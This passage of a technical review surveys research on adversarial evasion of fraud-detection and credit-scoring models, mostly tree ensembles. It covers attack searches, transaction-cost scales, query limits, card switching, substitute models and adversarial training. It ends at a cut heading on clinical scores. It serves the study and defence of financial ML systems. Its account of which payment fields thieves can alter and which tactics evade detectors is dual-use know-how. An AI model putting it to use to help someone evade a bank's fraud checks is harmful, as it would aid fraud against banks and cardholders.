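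Their method therefore attacks a few hundred records, notes which fields change, and freezes all the others at their original values. The result of any test on a frozen field is then known, so the method can remove the branches that the record can't reach and search a much smaller ensemble. An adversarial input for the smaller ensemble also works on the full one, because it would never enter the removed branches. If the search fails, an adversarial input may still exist, since it might require changing a frozen field. A second version of the method, called "mixed", therefore repeats each failed search on the full ensemble.

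They tested it on ten data sets with 33 to 784 fields, using both the exact method and Veritas, a faster heuristic search that looks for the most confident error within a given budget instead of the smallest change. The average speed-up was 7.7 times. The largest came with Veritas on a forest trained on road-safety records, where 10,000 searches took 52 minutes on the full ensemble and ran 36 times faster on the smaller ensembles. The mixed version was 4.5 times faster on that forest and no faster on one other. On an XGBoost model for HIGGS, the exact method took 3.7 hours for the 10,000 records. Freezing fields made it 2.8 times faster, and the mixed version made it 1.6 times faster. On six of the ten forests, the exact method reached the six-hour limit before finishing all the records.

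Although the searches with frozen fields varied only about a fifth of the fields, they missed an average of 6.4% of the adversarial inputs that a full search found, and 11.8% at worst. This miss rate is tolerable for generating training data but too high for certifying that a decision is safe.

The change they find may also be larger than necessary. If the method froze the time field in the toy detector at four minutes, the search would still find that lowering the amount from €300 to €100 gets the payment through. It would miss the option of spending €250 and waiting six more minutes, though a thief who had to leave the shop before then couldn't use that option anyway.

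## A card-fraud detector attacked through its raw transaction fields

The toy detector tests only the amount of a payment and the time since the last one, and a thief can change both. A production detector relies heavily on figures that the bank calculates from earlier payments, which a thief can influence only indirectly. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) attacked a detector of this kind and then trained it to resist. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and they used a payment network's records.

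The researchers sampled every card with a fraudulent payment and 5% of the cards without one, about 180 million transactions in all. After computing the features, they kept only card-not-present payments, such as online purchases. There were 34 million of these, and 1.2% were fraudulent. They trained the model on the first ten weeks, tuned it on the next four and tested it on the last six.

The model was a LightGBM ensemble with about 250 features that domain experts had designed for a production system. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of honest payments, it caught 58% of the fraud. In 100,000 payments with a fraud rate of 1.2%, it would catch 696 of the 1,200 frauds, miss 504 even if no one tried to evade it, and raise 988 false alarms. On the full network, it would raise more false alarms for each fraud caught, because the sample left out 95% of the cards that had no fraud.

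### How one change reaches many features

A thief who buys something online chooses the payment's amount, time, card and internet connection. The payment system turns these raw fields into features before the model scores the payment. Some features are simple conversions, such as finding a phone number's country. Others, which Melo and colleagues call profiles, summarise a group of payments, for example by counting those made with the same card in the past 24 hours. A third kind combines profiles with the current payment, for example to measure how unusual its amount is for that card.

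A single change to a raw field can therefore alter many features at once. In the paper's example, a card's payments over the last hour total 1,200, including the current payment of 100. If the thief lowers that payment to 50, the hourly sum falls to 1,150. If there were twelve payments in that hour, the average falls from 100 to about 96 and the ratio of the current payment to the average falls from 1 to 0.52, while the count stays at twelve. The thief cannot lower the sum without also lowering the average.

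An attack that edits aggregate features directly ignores how they are linked through the underlying transactions. Melo and colleagues point out that, to raise a card's 24-hour transaction count from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to move several other payments into the last 24 hours, and each of those also counts toward other aggregates, such as a merchant's daily total. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in online banking, where a standard attack may return a set of aggregates that no real transaction could produce. Researchers still often leave out these constraints. For example, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats every feature as mutable and enforces no rules between features.

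Melo and colleagues change the raw fields and then update the features computed from them, a process they call propagation. Propagation is exact for a sum when only the amount changes, because the program can adjust the sum by the difference. Changing the time is harder because moving a payment by an hour also changes which other payments fall inside each time window. Recomputing every profile (a feature that summarizes a group of payments over a time window) for every attempted attack would take too long, so they approximate. For a large group, such as all of a merchant's payments over a month, they look up the profile's average value at the new hour. For a small group, such as one card's payments, they train additional LightGBM models to predict the new profile from the old features and the length of the delay.

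Some of these predictions were poor, so the researchers dropped those profiles from the detector. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but the detector they attacked lacked some of the production system's features, and a thief might have found those features hard to control.

### What each change costs the thief

The distances in the previous sections treat a one-unit change as equally hard in every field. Melo and colleagues interviewed domain experts and gave each kind of change a difficulty score, on a scale where making all the largest changes together scores 100.

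| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, to between 2% and five times the original | up to 26 |
| Card reset | 33 |
| Card switch | 49 |

Network and location are cheap to change because a thief can disguise both with a virtual private network. A card reset keeps the issuer and the other card details but changes the card's identity, so its profiles start over. In a card switch, the thief uses a completely different card, which adds a further 16 to the cost.

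The cost of changing an amount grows with the logarithm of the factor by which it changes, and the cost of a delay grows with the logarithm of its length in milliseconds. If both formulas are scaled to reach the maximum in the table, halving the amount costs about 4.6, a one-minute delay about 9.8 and a one-week delay 18. A one-minute delay therefore costs more than twice as much as halving the amount, although few thieves would rather give up half the money than wait a minute. The researchers describe the numbers as illustrative.

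The choice of costs can determine which attack counts as smaller. In the toy example, cutting the €300 payment to €250 and waiting six minutes was a much smaller change by L1 distance than cutting it to €100 (56 against 200). On Feedzai's cost scale, the first attack scores about 12.6 and the second about 7.3, so the second is smaller.

### Searching for a way past the detector

The simplest search in the study is random. For each payment, it generates 500 altered versions, each with a few randomly chosen changes that fit the budget, and succeeds if any version gets past the detector. The success rate rose from about 20% with small budgets to about 80% with large ones, levelling off well before the budget reached 100.

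Resetting and switching the card were especially effective. Fraudsters already abandon blocked cards for fresh ones, and a fresh card has no suspicious history for the detector to use. The 80% success rate therefore partly reflects how much the detector depends on card history. Budgets below 33 rule out any change of card, so the lower success rates there better measure how easily a thief can disguise a payment on the same card.

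The researchers also tried searches guided by the model's scores. Stochastic coordinate descent takes the fields in random order, tries a range of values for each, and keeps the best. One version chose the value with the lowest fraud score, and another chose the value that lowered the score most relative to its cost. Both did worse than random search except at the largest budget, possibly because they got stuck in the kind of dead end described earlier. Greedy search, which makes the best single-field change at each step, needs many more scores from the model, but it beat random search at nearly every budget. The researchers left changes of time out of this comparison because they made the attacks four times slower.

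### Training on the altered payments

To harden the detector, Melo and colleagues replaced a share of the fraudulent payments in the training data with versions altered by the attack, still labelled as fraud, and continued boosting. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process until its performance stopped improving. This method changes only the training data, whereas robust splitting changes how each tree picks its thresholds. They settled on altering 5% of the fraud. Larger shares made the model robust sooner, but it ended up about as robust and did worse on unaltered payments.

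The researchers measured performance by partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42 on unaltered payments. Moderate attacks lowered its score by about 30%, to roughly 0.29 if the percentage is relative, and the most aggressive attacks made it no better than guessing. The hardened models avoided most of this loss, but they did 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary model on unaltered test payments, and those trained on the strongest attacks lost the most. The chosen configuration had lost only about 1% on the validation data, so the validation results understated the loss on unaltered payments.

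A larger training budget did not always make the model more robust. A model trained against attacks costing up to 65 was about as robust as one trained against attacks costing up to 82, partly because both budgets allow the same kinds of change. The model trained with a budget of 30 was more robust than the others against low-cost attacks. A bank that expects thieves to change transaction amounts and locations would therefore want a different model from a bank that expects them to use many new cards.

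The value of hardening depends on how much fraud is adversarial. Partial AUC is an average over fraudulent payments, so the break-even share can be estimated. Suppose moderate attacks lower the ordinary model's partial AUC by 30%, while the hardened model loses nothing beyond the 4% to 7% caused by hardening. This assumption favors the hardened model. Hardening is then worthwhile only if thieves alter more than 13% to 23% of fraudulent payments in this way. If the attacks reduce the ordinary model to guessing, about 7% is enough. The study does not estimate the actual share.

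Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that a bank that underestimates the threat of adversarial attacks leaves itself exposed, while one that overestimates it raises false alarms or misses ordinary fraud every day.

The Feedzai results also come from one private data set, so outsiders can't check them. The researchers trained and tested the hardened models with the same kinds of change and the same costs, so a thief who finds a change they didn't think of may do better than the attacks they tested. As a vendor, Feedzai has an interest in showing that its product can be hardened, though the paper also reports how badly the ordinary model did.

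### How many tries a thief gets

The most serious objection to the attack results is that they allow 500 tries, when a bank would probably block the card after a few refusals. The cost scale covers only the final change, not the up to 499 attempts before it, although the cost of changing the amount includes a general allowance for the risk of losing cards. Melo and colleagues acknowledge in their review of earlier work that real attackers get a limited number of queries.

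An 80% success rate within 500 tries doesn't show how often an attack would succeed within five. If every payment were equally hard to disguise, each random try would work about 0.3% of the time, and five tries would succeed only 1.6% of the time. If instead some payments were easy to disguise and others impossible, the rate after five tries could be close to 80%. The paper doesn't report how many tries the successful attacks needed, so the five-try rate could be anywhere between those two figures. The greedy search is even less realistic for a thief, because it needs the model's score after every attempt.

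Counting all queries equally also understates the burden on the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a query flagged as bad by a security system hurts the attacker more than an accepted one, since it can lead to a suspended account. They found that existing attacks that use only the model's decisions make many flagged queries, which probably makes them ineffective against such systems. Attacks designed around this difference are still at an early stage, even for images, according to Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*.

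Lunghi and colleagues (2023) describe further complications for attackers in payment fraud. Stolen cards cost money. An accepted payment may mislead the attacker, because investigators can still review it later and block the card. Every card has its own history, so a payment that works on one may fail on another, and the bank keeps updating its model. Some features, such as the recent number of frauds at a shop's terminal, are unknown to anyone outside the bank. A thief with unlimited cards could avoid most of these problems by using each card once. Lunghi and colleagues consider it an open question how many cards a real attacker would need.

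Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, simulated an attacker who cannot test a transaction without attempting fraud. The attacker's program learns from each acceptance or refusal which values to try next. The table shows the cumulative share of attempts that succeeded against a random forest trained on synthetic card payments, combined with a rule that refused extreme values. The rows differ in which profiles the attacker neither knows nor controls.

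| Profiles out of the attacker's reach | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Terminal history | 12% | 28% | 53% |
| Customer history | 32% | 57% | 74% |
| Both | 24% | 25% | 28% |

Even when the attacker controlled every feature, 255 of the first 300 attempts failed, and in this simulation the attacker can also lose the card after a refusal. The last row comes closest to the situation of someone who has bought a stolen card number and knows nothing else. In that case the program learned almost nothing in 4,000 attempts. Drawing values at random from a plausible range worked 26% of the time, and the forest already missed 18% of ordinary fraud. Profiles that a thief can't see or change appear to be a strong defence on their own.

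A neural network that was equally good at catching ordinary fraud did far worse under attack. When the attacker had no access to either history, 80% of the first 300 attempts and 97% of the first 4,000 succeeded. Kantchelian and colleagues found the opposite on handwritten digits, where tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade, so a robustness ranking from one kind of data and attack may not hold for another.

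The forest also did much worse on real payments. On a public set of European card transactions, the attacker succeeded in 46% of the first 300 attempts and 64% of the first 4,000, even with a quarter of the features fixed and half of them unknown. But the data set's publisher had scrambled the original fields into anonymous combinations, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control. They also balanced fraudulent and honest payments in all their data, whereas fraud is rare among the payments a real detector checks. Neither set of results can be used to estimate how many cards a thief would need to get past a working bank's detector.

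A thief with data to train a substitute model can avoid most of the failed attempts by testing transfers on it first. In the study by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker trains the substitute on old leaked transactions or on another bank's transactions, discards every planned transfer that it flags, and submits the rest. Between 60% and 100% of the attacks got through, depending on the detector. Knowing more about the target detector made little difference unless the attacker knew everything about it. The customers' transactions came from a real banking group, but the researchers generated the frauds used to train supervised detectors.

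This approach needs a month of the victim's transaction history (18 transactions on average), which the attacker would obtain through malware or phishing. Lunghi and colleagues argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that infecting each victim's device is far harder than stealing a card number, so such attacks may be too slow to threaten a whole payment system.

The query limit makes the Feedzai study a weaker forecast of what thieves will do, but it matters less for the training method. Feedzai can query its own model as often as it likes, and a detector that resists a search that uses the model's scores and hundreds of tries should also resist a thief who makes the same kinds of change with less information. It is still unclear whether protection against such a capable attacker justifies losing 4% to 7% of performance on ordinary fraud.

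### A test on a live system

Two years before the Feedzai study, a team at Sony submitted altered transactions to a fraud system in daily use. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) developed its method first on German Credit, a public table of 1,000 loan applications. The team trained an XGBoost model and treated the rejected applications as frauds. Three standard attacks from a software library, including ZOO and HopSkipJump, initially got none of the 82 tested applications past the model.

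The attacks initially failed because the library was set to treat only risk scores above 0.5 as rejections, whereas the researchers had set the model's cut-off at 0.192 because the data contained few risky cases. An application with a score of 0.275 was already below 0.5, so an attack would stop there and report success, although the model still rejected the application. Correcting the cut-off raised the success rate of all three attacks from 0% to 100%, with no limit on how large the changes could be.

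Many of the first successful inputs were impossible records. With HopSkipJump, 87% of the values were unrealistic, such as a yes-or-no field that was neither 0 nor 1. Cartella and colleagues then rounded such values to legal ones and locked four fields that an applicant can't edit, including age and credit history, but the success rate stayed at 100%. In one case, changing the status of the applicant's current account was enough to lower the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

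They also steered the attacks away from fields that a human investigator would be likely to check. For one of the three attacks, this reduced the number of changes to such fields from 592 to 214 across all the applications. *FRAUD-RLA* describes this kind of disguise as unnecessary in card fraud, because investigators look at only a few of the most suspicious payments, so a thief who gets past the automatic check rarely has to deceive a person.

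For the live test, the Sony team used a substitute model to create 44 altered versions of fraudulent transactions and submitted them to the production system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals. It accepted six of the 44 automatically, without human review, a success rate of 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The attack did not depend on hundreds of queries to the real system, so it avoids much of the objection that such attacks need too many. But the method assumes that the attacker has the training data, which a company's own researchers can obtain far more easily than a thief can. The paper omits the system's purpose and model type for confidentiality, so the result may not concern a tree ensemble.

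This authorised test is the closest any of these studies comes to a documented evasion of a working fraud model. None of them describes criminals computing adversarial inputs to get past one, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Paladini and colleagues (2023) note that only a small fraction of research demonstrates such attacks in fraud detection, and companies have good reason not to disclose successful ones. A bank might not recognise one either, since a payment that a thief had adjusted to evade the model would look the same in its records as any other fraud the model missed.

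## Credit scoring: attacks that must obey the rules of a loan file

The contents of a loan file come from several parties. The applicant states an income and asks for an amount, a credit bureau supplies the record of past borrowing, and the lender adds its own figures, such as the interest rate. Some entries also determine others. For example, the amount, rate and number of months determine the exact monthly instalment, so a lender's software can reject a file with the wrong instalment before a model scores it. A feasible attack on a credit model must change only the entries that the attacker controls and keep the file consistent.

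### An overdraft model at a Luxembourg bank

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack on a random forest that the bank BGL BNP Paribas had built to decide overdraft requests. When a payment would take an account below zero, the forest either approves the overdraft or recommends refusal. Employees review the refusals, but approvals go through automatically, so an attacker who gets a bad request approved faces no human review. The forest had 500 trees up to eight levels deep and used 46 fields. It had an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.88 on 125,000 requests held back from training.

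The attack could change only 16 of the 46 fields. The other 30 included figures the bank controls, such as its rating of the customer's risk, and totals built up over the customer's history. An altered request also had to remain an overdraft, keep every field within its legal range and preserve the arithmetic links between fields. The paper gives the ratio of monthly debt repayments to monthly income as an example of such a link, but the researchers could not name the real fields because of a confidentiality agreement.

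Standard attacks changed many of the forest's decisions, but every altered request broke the bank's rules. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues designed one of these attacks for single trees. It reverses the tests along a path until the output changes. Ghamizi and colleagues applied it to the forest tree by tree, and it changed the decision on 75% of the requests. Two gradient attacks on a neural network trained to imitate the forest succeeded on 17% and 80%. After the researchers added rule checks to the tree attack, it produced a record that obeyed the rules from 0.2% of the requests and a changed decision from 26%, but no record met both conditions.

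In principle, the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues can include these rules as extra constraints. When Ghamizi and colleagues tried this on a public credit data set with half as many fields and simpler rules, the solver found no legal adversarial input in 20 hours.

Their own method, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It begins with 40 randomly altered copies of a refused request. In each round it compares copies in pairs, keeps the better of each pair, mixes the fields of the survivors to make new copies and changes a few values at random. After 10,000 rounds it returns the legal records that remain. "Better" means a lower value of

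1,000 × rule violations + 100 × (1 / overdraft amount) + 2 × probability of refusal + 1 × distance from the original.

The weights come from the bank's priorities. Legality matters most, followed by the size of the overdraft, since that is the money the bank could lose.

The researchers ran the search on 4,000 requests that the forest had correctly refused. For 17.2% of them, it found a legal record that the forest approved. For 8.45%, about 340 requests, the overdraft was also above 1,000 currency units, the researchers' threshold for relevance. The researchers emphasise the lower figure, which measures profitable evasion, but 17.2% is the better measure of how often the forest approves a legal request that it should refuse. When they removed the overdraft amount from the formula, the 17.2% figure rose slightly to 18.8%, but none of the overdrafts exceeded 1,000.

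An outsider could hardly repeat this search, which requires the forest's probability for hundreds of thousands of altered records per request. The 4,000 runs took about 24 days on the bank's own server. The attacker would have to be an insider or have a good copy of the model. Success also depended heavily on the 30 fixed fields. On average, one account in twelve allowed a profitable attack, so someone with a single account would usually fail, but a group with access to many accounts could look for one with a suitable history.

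To fix the model, the researchers retrained the forest on 4,000 of the successful requests, labelled as requests to refuse. They then repeated the search from 4,000 fresh requests and found no successful attacks. This suggests that the true success rate of this search is now below about 0.1%, though a different search might still get through. The paper doesn't report the retrained forest's accuracy on ordinary requests, and lower accuracy on such requests was the main drawback of hardening in the Feedzai study.

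### Where the rules enter the test

The 75% and 0% success rates of the tree attack show how much a result can depend on the treatment of the rules. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, made this the subject of a benchmark, a fixed set of data, models and attacks for comparing results. They used loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, and three sets of card or online payments: IEEE-CIS, the simulated Sparkov data, and CCFD, whose publisher had scrambled most of the fields. For each data set, they kept the model and the perturbation budget the same and changed only how the attack handled the rules:

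- **No rules.** The attack may change any field in any way within the budget.
- **Filter afterwards.** The attack runs as before, and a checker then discards the illegal records.
- **Rules inside the attack.** A repair step corrects the record after every move, and the attack continues from the corrected version.
- **Rules and a mutability mask.** The attack also leaves alone every field that the attacker could not change.

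For Lending Club, the main repair concerns the monthly instalment. If r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months, then

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

Consider a loan of $12,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, so the monthly rate r is 0.01. Since 1.01^36 is 1.430769, the instalment is 12,000 × 0.01430769 / 0.430769 = $398.57. Suppose an attack lowers the amount to $11,500 and raises the instalment to $410, because each change alone moves the score in the right direction. The correct instalment for $11,500 is $381.96, so no such loan can exist. Without rules, the record still counts as a success if the decision flips. A filter would remove it from the results. If the rules are built into the attack, the repair step replaces $410 with $381.96, and the attack then searches for other changes to offset the correction. If the mask also covers the interest rate,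 which the lender sets, the rate stays at 12%.

Filtering out invalid examples after an attack is a poor test of the model's robustness. An attack that changes the amount, rate and instalment independently will almost never satisfy the exact equation that links them, so the filter would remove nearly every example whether or not the model was robust.

The budget allowed each numerical field to move by 0.1 standard deviations. Based on the spread of values in a similar Lending Club sample, described in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), that is about $840 on the loan amount and $6,200 on annual income, an exaggeration that many applicants could make.

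Zeng and colleagues counted feasible flips, meaning altered records that changed the model's decision and satisfied all the rules. The counts in the table are averages over three runs, so they have decimals.

| Data set | No rules | Filter afterwards | Rules inside the attack | Rules and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
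| Sparkov | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

All of these counts come from a neural network with two hidden layers, not from trees. The attack was CAPGD, a gradient method from Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a paper on deep networks for tabular data.

On Lending Club, the count rises from 3.7 to 2,832.3 with the same network and budget. A lender that had only filtered would have thought the network almost immune. The test set held about 26,800 loans, so 2,832 is about 11% of the loans attacked, or more if the researchers attacked only some of them.

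That share counts every change of decision, including changes from "will repay" to "will default", which no applicant would want. The paper does not separate the two directions, so the share cannot be read as the fraction of bad borrowers who could get a loan. The network was also weak, with a PR-AUC of 0.308 on data where guessing gives 0.20. A model whose scores barely separate good loans from bad ones is likely to have many loans close to its cut-off, where small changes are enough to flip the decision.

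### What the benchmark measured on trees

CAPGD needs gradients, which XGBoost does not provide, so Zeng and colleagues tested their boosted trees with two black-box attacks, Square Attack and HopSkipJump. They ran both attacks without enforcing the rules, and also ran Square Attack with a filter afterwards. They did not build the repair step or the mask into either attack. FraudBench therefore does not measure how often an attacker who obeys the rules can evade a tree ensemble, although it presents its inclusion of tree models as an advantage.

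Its results for XGBoost are PR-AUC scores:

| Data set | Score from guessing | Square Attack, no rules | Square Attack, filtered | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card fraud) | 0.002 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.002 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.060 |
| Lending Club | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.360 | 0.185 |
| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.678 | not run |

In the first row, the same kind of model on the same card payments scores 0.774 under Square Attack, which changed fewer than one decision per run on average, and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which left the model no better than guessing. An analyst who ran only Square Attack would have reported a robust fraud detector. In the experiments of Rajhans and Khawarey, however, Square Attack usually did more damage to XGBoost than HopSkipJump did, so an analyst cannot tell in advance which of the two will be the weaker test.

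The gap may come partly from the size of the changes. Square Attack stays within a fixed budget, but the paper states no limit on how far HopSkipJump may move a record. If HopSkipJump's changes were much larger than 0.1 standard deviations, the detector could be hard to evade with small changes and easy to evade with large ones. An exact method could settle this by computing the smallest change that would let each payment evade the detector.

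The card-fraud figures also come from very little data. The researchers used a tenth of the data set and tested on a fifth of that, so each run had about 5,700 test payments, roughly ten of them fraudulent. This helps explain why the 0.774 has a standard deviation of 0.223, but random variation of that size could not plausibly account for a fall to 0.002. The HopSkipJump results come from only two runs for IEEE-CIS and one for Lending Club, but they roughly agree with the Square Attack results.

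The filtered column may overstate how well the models resist attack. For the neural network on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, none of CAPGD's altered records were legal, yet the filtered scores match the scores without any attack to three decimal places, probably because the original record replaced each discarded one. If so, filtered scores largely measure ordinary accuracy. This affects model choice. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first of three under Square Attack without rules and XGBoost ranks last, but filtering reverses the order. XGBoost's first place after filtering is therefore weak evidence that it resists attack.

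Thibault Simonetto, Salah Ghamizi and Maxime Cordy published TabularBench, the main general benchmark in this area, in 2024. It provides explicit constraints for each data set, attacks that respect them and a public leaderboard. Zeng and colleagues describe the leaderboard as covering deep learning models for tabular data, so a bank that uses LightGBM could reuse the constraints but would not find scores for tree ensembles there either.

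### A loan forest under rule-abiding attack

An earlier study, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021), did attack a tree ensemble on Lending Club data while enforcing the rules during the search. The researchers trained a random forest of 125 trees on 915,000 loans to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. Its AUC was 0.72, the same as a neural network they trained for comparison. Each loan file had 47 fields, and the researchers kept the 19 that Lending Club controls fixed. The remaining fields had to stay within the range seen in training and satisfy ten relationships, including the instalment formula.

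Their attack, MoEvA2, succeeds the one used on the Luxembourg bank. It also evolves a population of altered files, but it minimises predicted risk, the size of the change and rule violations as three separate objectives, so it needs no weights to combine them. It preferentially selects files that no other file beats on all three. The researchers start the population as exact copies of the original file, which obeys the rules by definition, because they found that this worked better than starting from random files.

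All 4,000 starting loans had ended in default, so the attack succeeded when the model classified a bad loan as good, as a dishonest applicant would want. With every field scaled from 0 to 1, the total L2 change could not exceed 0.2, enough to move four fields by a tenth of their range each. The attack succeeded on 41.51% of the loans against the forest and 97.48% against the neural network. An adapted version of the Papernot attack, which ignores the rules, produced no feasible input against the forest.

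The forest was clearly harder to evade with this search, but that does not show that it is safer. MoEvA2 uses the model's score to identify promising altered files, and a forest's score is constant inside a box, so the search may have missed feasible evasions for some of the 58% of loans on which it failed. The exact method could in principle check this, but its failure on the simpler credit data suggests that the rules would make it slow.

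Simonetto and colleagues also tried two defences. They retrained on successful attacks, as the Luxembourg team had done, and they added columns to the file. Each added column records whether exactly one of two chosen fields is at or above its average, and a new rule requires this entry to be correct. If an attack moves income from below average to above it, the added entry must also change, which may push the score back.

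| Defence | Success against the forest | Success against the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.51% | 97.48% |
| Retraining on attacks | 3.90% | 85.20% |
| Added columns | 19.73% | 80.43% |
| Both | 0.77% | 77.43% |

Retraining cut the attack's success rate against the forest by a factor of more than ten, while the network stayed easy to evade. The attacker's budget in these tests was four times the one used to generate the training examples, which makes the result more convincing than a test at the same budget. But retraining a forest that detects malware lowered the success rate only from 39.30% to 37.69%.

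Some of the fall from 41.51% to 19.73% with the added columns may reflect a harder search problem rather than a safer forest. A lender would compute these columns itself from the application, so a real applicant could never get them wrong, but MoEvA2 has to satisfy them as extra rules by trial and error. The same doubt applies to the 0.77%, but not to the 3.90%. An attack that recalculated the columns after every change, as FraudBench does with the instalment, would show how much the columns actually protect the forest.

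### Whether fixed fields protect the lender

Even if all these numbers are correct, they may not describe a danger. Much of the data that predicts default comes from the credit bureau's records or the lender's own figures, and an applicant cannot edit a history of missed payments or delete an old account. Studies that let an attack change such fields show where a model's decision boundaries lie, but they overstate how far a borrower could exploit them.

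The mask in FraudBench had opposite effects on the two main data sets. On Lending Club, freezing the fields outside the borrower's control raised the number of feasible flips from 2,071 to 2,832. Without the mask, 73.2% of the flips were legal, which implies about 2,830 flips in all. With the mask, the total was practically the same, but every flip was legal. The instalment repair does not correct other errors, such as more open accounts than total accounts, but an attack that cannot change the bureau's fields cannot make that error. It could still flip about as many decisions by changing the fields left to the borrower, such as income, loan amount, purpose and term.

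On IEEE-CIS, the constraints removed most of the attack's effect. The implied total fell from about 198 flips to 4.3, and the network's PR-AUC recovered from 0.079 to 0.412, close to its 0.433 without any attack. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on the overlap between the fields a model relies on and the fields an attacker controls. A lender can measure that overlap on its own model but can't infer it just from knowing that some fields are fixed.

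Both counts have weaknesses, which bias them in different directions. The Lending Club figure probably overstates the scope for fraud, because a lender may check a stated income against payslips, and because the figure counts honest changes to the loan request along with false statements about income. A borrower who asks for $500 less, or for a different term, has told no lie, and the model may be right to judge the new loan differently.

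The IEEE-CIS figure probably understates what a thief could do. Zeng and colleagues call their mask for this data set conservative, and many of the data set's fields are opaque internal risk measures, so it is hard to tell which ones a thief can influence. A mask also freezes some fields that a thief can change indirectly, as in the Feedzai study.

As described, the test's budget also prevents it from switching a payment from one card type to another, although a thief with two stolen cards could make that switch. If no yes-or-no column for card type can move by more than 0.1, the 1 in the correct column can fall only to 0.9 and the zeros in the others can rise only to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest column back to 1 and the rest to 0, which always restores the original card type. The limit of 0.2 in the study by Simonetto and colleagues rules out such switches too, since changing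 a single yes-or-no field has a distance of 1.

For tree ensembles, the sceptic's argument is still largely untested. The Luxembourg forest approved legal versions of 17.2% of the refused requests even with 30 of its 46 fields frozen, so fixed fields did not make it safe. The attack on the Lending Club forest, with 19 of 47 fields frozen, succeeded more often, at 41.51%. The bank's larger number of fixed fields may not explain the difference, because the models, data, rules and attacks also differed. It is unclear, too, whether the fields "under the control of the Lending Club" include the bureau's records. Neither study ran the same attack on one forest with and without the mask, which would show how freezing fields affects the success rate.

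### Two recent studies of other models

In a September 2026 study, Niewzwaag and colleagues tested logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, but no tree models, on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans. They limited the attacks to six fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, the share of the credit limit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

Restricting the attacks to the six fields made them much weaker. In a preliminary test with every field free, two gradient attacks with a budget of 0.1 lowered the AUC from about 0.90 to 0.78 and 0.74. With only the six fields open, the same attacks left all three models with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.88. This supports the sceptic, whereas the mask in FraudBench gave no protection on loans from the same lender. However, the two studies measured different things, since AUC reflects the ranking of all the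 loans and a flip concerns a single loan near the cut-off. Under attack, logistic regression predicted about 7% fewer defaults, which a lender might notice more than the lower AUC.

The two studies also differ in which fields the attack may change. Niewzwaag and colleagues fixed the loan amount and term, which a borrower chooses freely, but allowed changes to the card balance, which a borrower can change only by paying off or running up debt. Both studies set a budget of 0.1, but on different scales. In one, it is a tenth of a standard deviation, or about $6,200 of income. In the other, it is a tenth of the field's range, and the highest income in the raw table is $8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling, so the permitted change in income was probably well below $870,000, but it may still have been far larger than $6,200.

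The models' AUC of 0.90 without attack is much higher than the 0.72 that Simonetto and colleagues obtained on Lending Club data. They warned that most prepared versions of the data contain information that gives away the outcome. If the newer sample has a field with such information and the attacks could not change it, the models would look more accurate and more robust than a lender could expect.

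After adversarial training on gradient attacks, the neural network reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.96 on attacked loans, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary network on untouched ones. This result is suspect, because tampering should not make a borrower easier to judge. A likely explanation is that the attacks were designed to push defaulters towards the "fully paid" class, so the alterations contained information about the true outcome that the network learned to use. The gain also carried over only weakly to random corruption of the fields, as one would expect if the network had partly learned to recognise a particular attack.

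*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) tested only one type of model, a neural network with two hidden layers, on a credit-default data set. A one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.05 on standardised fields lowered the model's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. The paper also estimates that attacks raise the loan portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. Expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the debt lost times the amount owed. If the probability comes from the attacked model, as it appears to, the 5% is a change in the lender's forecast, not money lost to dishonest borrowers. The paper describes a step that keeps altered records plausible but calls it optional, so it is unclear how far the records behind these figures obey the rules of a loan file.

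Baviskar suggests that a lender could replace the network with gradient-boosted trees and leave the rest of the testing procedure unchanged. But both attacks in that procedure follow the gradient. If the software ran on trees at all, it would return each loan file unaltered and report that the attack had not reduced the model's performance.

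## Clinical risk scores: who could alter the inputs, and what is known

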